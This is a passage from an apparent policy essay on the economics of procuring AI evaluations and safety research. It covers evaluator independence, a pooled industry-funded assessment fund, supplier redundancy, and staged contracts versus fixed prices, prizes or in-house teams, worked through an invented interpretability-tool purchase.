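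Conflict-of-interest clauses deal with the evaluator's own finances and staff. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists the main dangers as reliance on one client, shares or bonuses tied to a developer's success, and hopes of a job there. It recommends rotating evaluators who work with a single company and creating a protected channel for reporting interference. It also cites research on financial auditing that found such incentives push auditors' findings toward what managers want.

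Strict independence rules shrink an already small market. Many people who understand advanced models have worked at AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell. Even if they don't evaluate their former employer's models, they might profit from a harsh report on a competitor. But banning all of them could leave an evaluator without its best staff. Rotating evaluators also makes the work slower, since each new one has to learn the company's systems.

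The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes the AI Office's plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. When there are few suppliers, a score is more useful than a pass or fail because it lets a buyer choose an evaluator with a small conflict of interest over one who doesn't understand the model. Experts from 19 organizations discussed the proposal in July. The Commission chose participants partly for their experience evaluating general-purpose models, so the number gives a rough idea of how small the field is.

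### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie also propose changing who pays the assessors. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company spending $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the first members and provide the first money.

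The proposal cites as a warning Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Under its terms, a company could no longer reward a lenient assessor with its next contract. The sums are also large for this market. Five companies that each spent $60 billion would provide $150 million a year, while the EU tender pays about €3 million a year.

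Critics can fairly object that industry money would still shape the market. The companies compete, but they would all benefit from easier tests. The fund would also decide, with industry's advice, who qualifies as an assessor and which methods to approve, so organizations that wanted its money would build their work around those methods. If contributions were voluntary, a company that provided a third of the budget could threaten to leave after a bad year. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which sells assessments and could gain from such a fund, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

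A compulsory levy would stop companies from threatening to leave the fund, and a public body could set the methods. The fund would then be a clear improvement on letting each company hire its own assessor. To work well, it would still need legal rights of access, because paying an assessor doesn't make a company open its systems.

### One supplier or two

An agency that finds a good evaluator has to decide whether to give it all the work or keep a second one in business. Suppose the agency needs £2 million of evaluations a year for four years. Giving a second supplier part of the work costs an extra £250,000 a year, or £1 million in total, because both suppliers need secure computers and staff who know the agency's systems.

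Replacing a sole supplier would cost the agency £600,000, so the supplier can charge up to that much extra at renewal. There is also a 10% chance each year that the supplier drops out, perhaps because an AI company buys it, causing a delay that costs the agency £1.5 million. Over four years, that risk costs £600,000 on average. A second supplier that removed both problems would be worth £1.2 million, slightly more than it costs.

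The answer changes if the two suppliers are likely to fail together. Suppose both depend on the same developer for access, and half of the risk comes from that developer cutting it off. The second supplier would then be worth only £900,000, because both would lose access at once.

A second evaluator can also catch the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example, an evaluation that cleared 60% of dangerous models left a 6.6% chance that a cleared model was dangerous. If a second evaluator is equally fallible but makes its mistakes independently, and both clear the model, the chance falls to 4.2%. If both run the same public tests, the chance may hardly fall. An agency that pays for a second evaluator should therefore choose one with different methods, even if a more conventional evaluator scores slightly higher.

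Some agencies can get much of the benefit of a second supplier for less money. If the agency owns the test software and requires good documentation, replacing the first supplier might cost £200,000 instead of £600,000, which leaves that supplier less room to raise its price. An institute like AISI can also use its own researchers as the second supplier. They can repeat a sample of the contractor's tests and take over urgent ones if the contractor drops out. A contractor that knows this will be more careful about what it asks for at renewal.

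## One purchase priced five ways

In this invented example, a government agency wants to buy an interpretability tool that finds hidden goals in language models. The tool would be worth $14 million to the agency. Building it costs $4 million if the problem is easy and $20 million if it is hard, and the two are equally likely. For another $1 million, researchers can do early work that shows which it is before building the tool. Both sides know these figures, the agency can tell a working tool from a broken one, and competition keeps suppliers' average profit at zero.

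### The agency's average gain

If the agency reimburses costs until the tool is finished, it pays $12 million on average and gains $2 million. Under a fixed price, the supplier adds $1.5 million for taking the risk, so the agency pays $13.5 million and gains $0.5 million. These figures leave out any savings that a fixed price encourages the supplier to make. The fixed price would beat reimbursement only if competition passed more than $1.5 million of those savings on to the agency.

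With a staged contract, a program manager pays $1 million for the early work, then pays $4 million to finish the project if it is easy or stops if it is hard. The average gain is 0.5 × ($14 million − $4 million) − $1 million = $4 million.

A prize has to cover the entrant's early work as well. An entrant who spends $1 million to find out whether the problem is easy, and builds the tool only if it is, breaks even when the prize is $6 million. The agency pays half the time and gains $4 million on average. If it wants two entrants and both use the same method, each wins only half the prizes paid, so the prize has to rise to $12 million. The second team adds only cost, so the agency's average gain falls to $1 million.

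An in-house team large enough to do the early work and build the easy version costs $5 million over the period, whatever it finds. This option matches the staged contract only if the project's share of that cost averages no more than $3 million. To achieve that, the agency has to find equally valuable work for all of the $4 million of team time left over if the problem is hard. If the team sits idle instead, the average gain is $2 million.

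| Approach | Gain if easy | Gain if hard | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs reimbursed to completion | $10 million | −$6 million | $2 million |
| Fixed price of $13.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Staged contract, stopped if hard | $9 million | −$1 million | $4 million |
| $6 million prize, one entrant | $8 million | $0 | $4 million |
| $12 million prize, two entrants with the same method | $2 million | $0 | $1 million |
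| In-house team, spare time fully used | $9 million | −$1 million | $4 million |
| In-house team, spare time wasted | $9 million | −$5 million | $2 million |

### Where the gain comes from

The best results in the table all come from learning the tool's cost early and stopping if it is too high. Without the early work, the agency spends $20 million on a tool worth $14 million half the time. Avoiding that loss saves $3 million on average and the early work costs $1 million, so the agency's gain rises from $2 million to $4 million. The pricing rule hardly matters, since the agency gains $4 million whether the manager reimburses the costs of each stage or pays a fixed price for each. If the agency paid for the early work and then finished the tool regardless, it would gain only $1 million.

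Even the fixed-price contract could in principle end well. A contractor that finds the problem hard before building anything would lose $6.5 million by finishing, while the agency would lose only $0.5 million if it never got the tool. Both would be better off if the contractor paid, say, $3 million to cancel. But the contractor may not have the money, and the two sides may fight over the terms, as the Navy and its contractors did over the A-12.

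*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. It compares an ordinary contract, which pays only for the final outcome, with one that also pays at a midpoint and one that lets the buyer terminate at the midpoint. When the midpoint shows only how promising the project is, the right to terminate can do much better than the ordinary contract, while midpoint payments can only match it. Midpoint payments help when the midpoint also reveals what the contractor did in the first stage. A terminated contractor gets nothing in this model, so the contract with termination resembles the $6 million prize more than a contract that pays for the early work.

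The agency also has to be willing to stop. If it stops a hard project with probability *d* and otherwise finishes it, its average gain in millions of dollars is

1 + 3*d*

An agency that would stop less than a third of the time should therefore skip the early work and reimburse costs to completion. An agency might well stop that rarely. ARPA-E's program directors review every project each quarter and can recommend ending it. Yet the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that only 25 of 440 completed projects had ended early, although 39% had received the worst rating in at least one quarter. On average, project budgets grew by $0.2 million and schedules by half a year. These figures don't prove that the directors were too lenient, because some projects recovered after several bad quarters. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E staff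 reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance, but most often changed the timeline.

### If the contractor defaults

Suppose the fixed-price contractor has few assets and walks away if the problem is hard. If the agency pays only on delivery, its average gain falls from $0.5 million to $0.25 million, because it has paid a premium for protection against a hard problem and didn't get that protection. If the agency has already made $5 million of progress payments and can't recover them, it loses $2.25 million on average.

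A contractor that plans to walk away can also underbid an honest one. It needs only $6 million to cover the early work and the easy case, while one that intends to finish whatever happens needs $13.5 million. If the agency pays on delivery, it has in effect offered a $6 million prize and gains $4 million on average. It does badly if it makes progress payments or has told a minister that the tool is certain to arrive. A buyer that needs the tool whether the work proves easy or hard should ask for a financial guarantee and expect to pay for it.

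Default does much less damage to the staged contract, because the agency never asks anyone to finish the hard version.

### If the buyer cannot verify the tool

Suppose anyone can produce a convincing fake for $0.5 million, and the agency's acceptance test passes a fake with probability *f*. Under the $6 million prize, an entrant that finds the problem hard gains by submitting a fake if *f* is above about 8%. If *f* is above 42%, faking pays better than building the tool even when the problem is easy. At 50%, an entrant would skip the early work, and the agency would lose $3 million on average.

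The staged contract has the same weakness if the manager pays for the second stage on delivery. Reimbursing costs removes most of the reward for faking, but the agency still doesn't know whether it has a working tool. The $14 million value is then doubtful too, because a tool that wrongly clears dangerous models could be worth less than nothing. The agency may therefore do better to spend its first million on the test.

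### If two entrants try independent methods

If the two entrants try different methods, and each method has an independent 50% chance of being easy, the chance that at least one is easy rises to 75%. Each entrant also wins more often, so a prize of $8 million is enough to attract both. The agency's average gain rises from $1 million to 0.75 × ($14 million − $8 million) = $4.5 million, slightly more than with one entrant.

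A program manager can raise the average gain further, to $5.5 million, by paying both teams for the early work and only one to finish. The extra $1 million comes from building only one tool when both methods are easy, where two prize entrants would each build one. Trying the second method only if the first proves hard raises the gain to $6 million but takes longer.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an early study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) favored parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Interpretability probably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how much computing the early work needs.

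### If the contractor hides the early finding

Like the team paid for each attempt, a contractor whose costs the agency reimburses may hide bad news by reporting that a hard problem is easy. If the agency discovers the truth after spending $4 million on construction, finishing would cost another $16 million, so it stops. Its average gain over both cases falls to $2 million. If the contractor hides the difficulty until it has spent more than $6 million, finishing costs less than the $14 million the tool is worth, so the agency does best to continue. The average gain is then only $1 million.

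A contractor can also overstate the difficulty. If the parties haven't agreed on a price for the second stage, a contractor that finds the problem easy can call it fairly difficult and ask for $13 million. An agency with no other supplier would accept, and would lose $0.5 million on average, counting what it paid for the early work.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied how a buyer can get an early warning from a contractor who knows first that a project is in trouble. They found that the buyer should pay more for admitted bad news than for a failure without warning, but less than for success. The buyer pays nothing extra for honesty if it doesn't change the project in response. But if it cancels the project, nobody learns how the project would have ended, so the buyer has less evidence of whether the contractor worked. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the buyer should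 commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money on.

If the agency can't observe the early work, a contractor could take the $1 million, do nothing and report that the problem is hard. The agency could instead pay nothing in advance, $0.2 million for a report of bad news and $6.2 million for a finished tool. The contractor then expects $0.2 million after costs whether or not it does the early work, so it is just willing to do it. The agency gains $3.8 million on average. Paying nothing for bad news and $6 million for the tool would be the same as offering the prize.

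Paying for the early work is safer when the contractor can't keep the money for itself. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) shows that when the buyer bears most of the cost of experiments, the best contract can give the buyer nearly all of the achievable gain. For instance, an agency could supply the computing and test models itself, so that the contractor provides only its staff's time.

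### Ending a staged contract in a fixed price

The agency can deal with both lies by agreeing on the price of the second stage before the first stage begins. It pays $1 million for the early work and $4.3 million on delivery of a finished tool, and either side may withdraw after the first stage. A contractor that has found the problem hard would lose $15.7 million by continuing, so it has no reason to hide the finding. If it has found the problem easy, it makes $0.3 million on the second stage. The agency's average gain is $3.85 million.

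*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) gives this arrangement some theoretical support. In one version of the model, the contractor may privately discover that the project is poor. The contractor gains nothing by hiding this if later pay wouldn't cover its costs on a poor project. The result requires that further work on a poor project is wasteful and that hearing no bad news is a good sign. Both conditions hold in the example.

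The agency doesn't need a precise estimate of the easy cost. At any price between $4 million and $20 million, the contractor will finish an easy project and abandon a hard one. A price of $6 million still leaves the agency a gain of $3 million. But at $3.5 million, the contractor declines even the easy project and the agency has spent $1 million for nothing, so it is better to set the price a little too high than a little too low.

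The agency could also hire one firm for the early work and another to build the tool. The first firm would then have no second-stage contract to lose. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026), in *Rewarding success and failure*, find that two firms are better when the main difficulty is getting the first firm to work hard, and one firm is better when the main difficulty is that it knows more than the buyer about the project's prospects. They assume that the contractor cannot quit after the first stage and builds something regardless of what it finds, so their results don't cover a contractor that defaults or an agency that stops the project.

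The overhaul text of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation permits such combinations by allowing contract types it doesn't describe, unless a law or the regulation itself prohibits them. It also lets officers invite bidders to propose an alternative type. For research that leads to production, the previous version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Contracting methods and contract type*, advised agencies to move from reimbursement to fixed prices as designs became firmer. It also advised them to avoid a final commitment, where possible, until early studies showed that development was probably feasible. Schwabe's *Federal acquisition regulations revised for R&D and construction* reports that the overhaul deleted this section as a duplicate of the rules on contract types. Those rules still advise agencies to move toward firmer prices, but their section on choosing a contract type doesn't repeat the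 advice to wait for evidence of feasibility, which is the source of the agency's $4 million gain.

Li notes that the Small Business Innovation Research program by default pays for development only after a project has passed a feasibility phase. In April 2026, President Trump signed a law reviving the program, which had lapsed, according to the law firm Covington.

A prize can also lead to a contract. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, by Che, Iossa and Rey, finds that when an innovation is valuable enough, the buyer should reward the innovator mainly by favoring it for the follow-on work, adding cash only when the value is especially high. For the interpretability tool, the follow-on work might be adapting it to each new model. That would suit a small team that wants steady income, but it would make the agency more dependent on that team.

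### A routine suite and an open-ended agenda

For a routine evaluation suite, early work to learn the cost is usually a waste. Suppose the suite is worth $3 million and costs either $1.8 million or $2.2 million, with equal odds. The agency would buy it at either cost, so paying $200,000 to learn the cost first cuts its average gain from $1 million to $0.8 million. A fixed price with a $50,000 risk premium gives a gain of $0.95 million. If competing suppliers expect to save $100,000 by managing the work carefully and lower their bids by that amount, the gain rises to $1.05 million, which makes the fixed price the best option.

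The agency can then reprice the suite as models change. The Federal Acquisition Regulation describes a fixed-price contract with *prospective price redetermination*, which sets a firm price for the first period and new prices at stated times afterward. This type of contract requires an accounting system that can support the new prices, and each later period should last at least 12 months. That could be too long for tests of new models, so separate short contracts may work better.

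An open-ended alignment agenda has the opposite problem, because the first $1 million seldom gives a clear answer. If the early work on the interpretability tool gave the right answer with probability *a*, and the agency finished every project that looked easy, its average gain in millions of dollars would be

8*a* − 4

At 75% accuracy, the gain is $2 million, no better than reimbursing costs without any early work. Alignment research may be less predictable than that, and it often has no finished product to which the funder could tie reimbursement. The funder therefore has to pay for effort in small stages and apply the earlier stopping rule.

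A researcher who privately gets a promising result may conceal it if reporting it would lower the reward for later success. Li's main finding is that the buyer loses nothing by ignoring such reports and basing those payments on time alone. The US National Institutes of Health does something similar. It generally sets each year's amount when it makes the award and uses progress reports to decide whether to continue funding. An alignment funder could do the same, but Li's model pays for a success that both sides can recognize, which many alignment projects lack.

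| Approach | Product it suits best | Main failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Routine evaluation suite | The supplier pads its price or defaults | Pay on delivery, and price short periods separately |
| Payment for effort | Open-ended alignment research | Work continues after the idea has failed | Set yearly sums in advance, and have technical staff read the experiment logs |
| Program manager | Interpretability tool whose difficulty early work can reveal | The contractor hides bad news, or the manager doesn't stop | Agree on the second-stage price and the grounds for stopping before work begins |
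| Payment for results | Tool or method with a test that is hard to fool | Fakes pass the test, or entrants duplicate each other | Keep some tests secret, and admit a few teams with different methods |
| Public institution | Urgent questions that keep changing | Staff sit idle or defend a hopeless project | Keep other useful work ready, and have outsiders review long projects |
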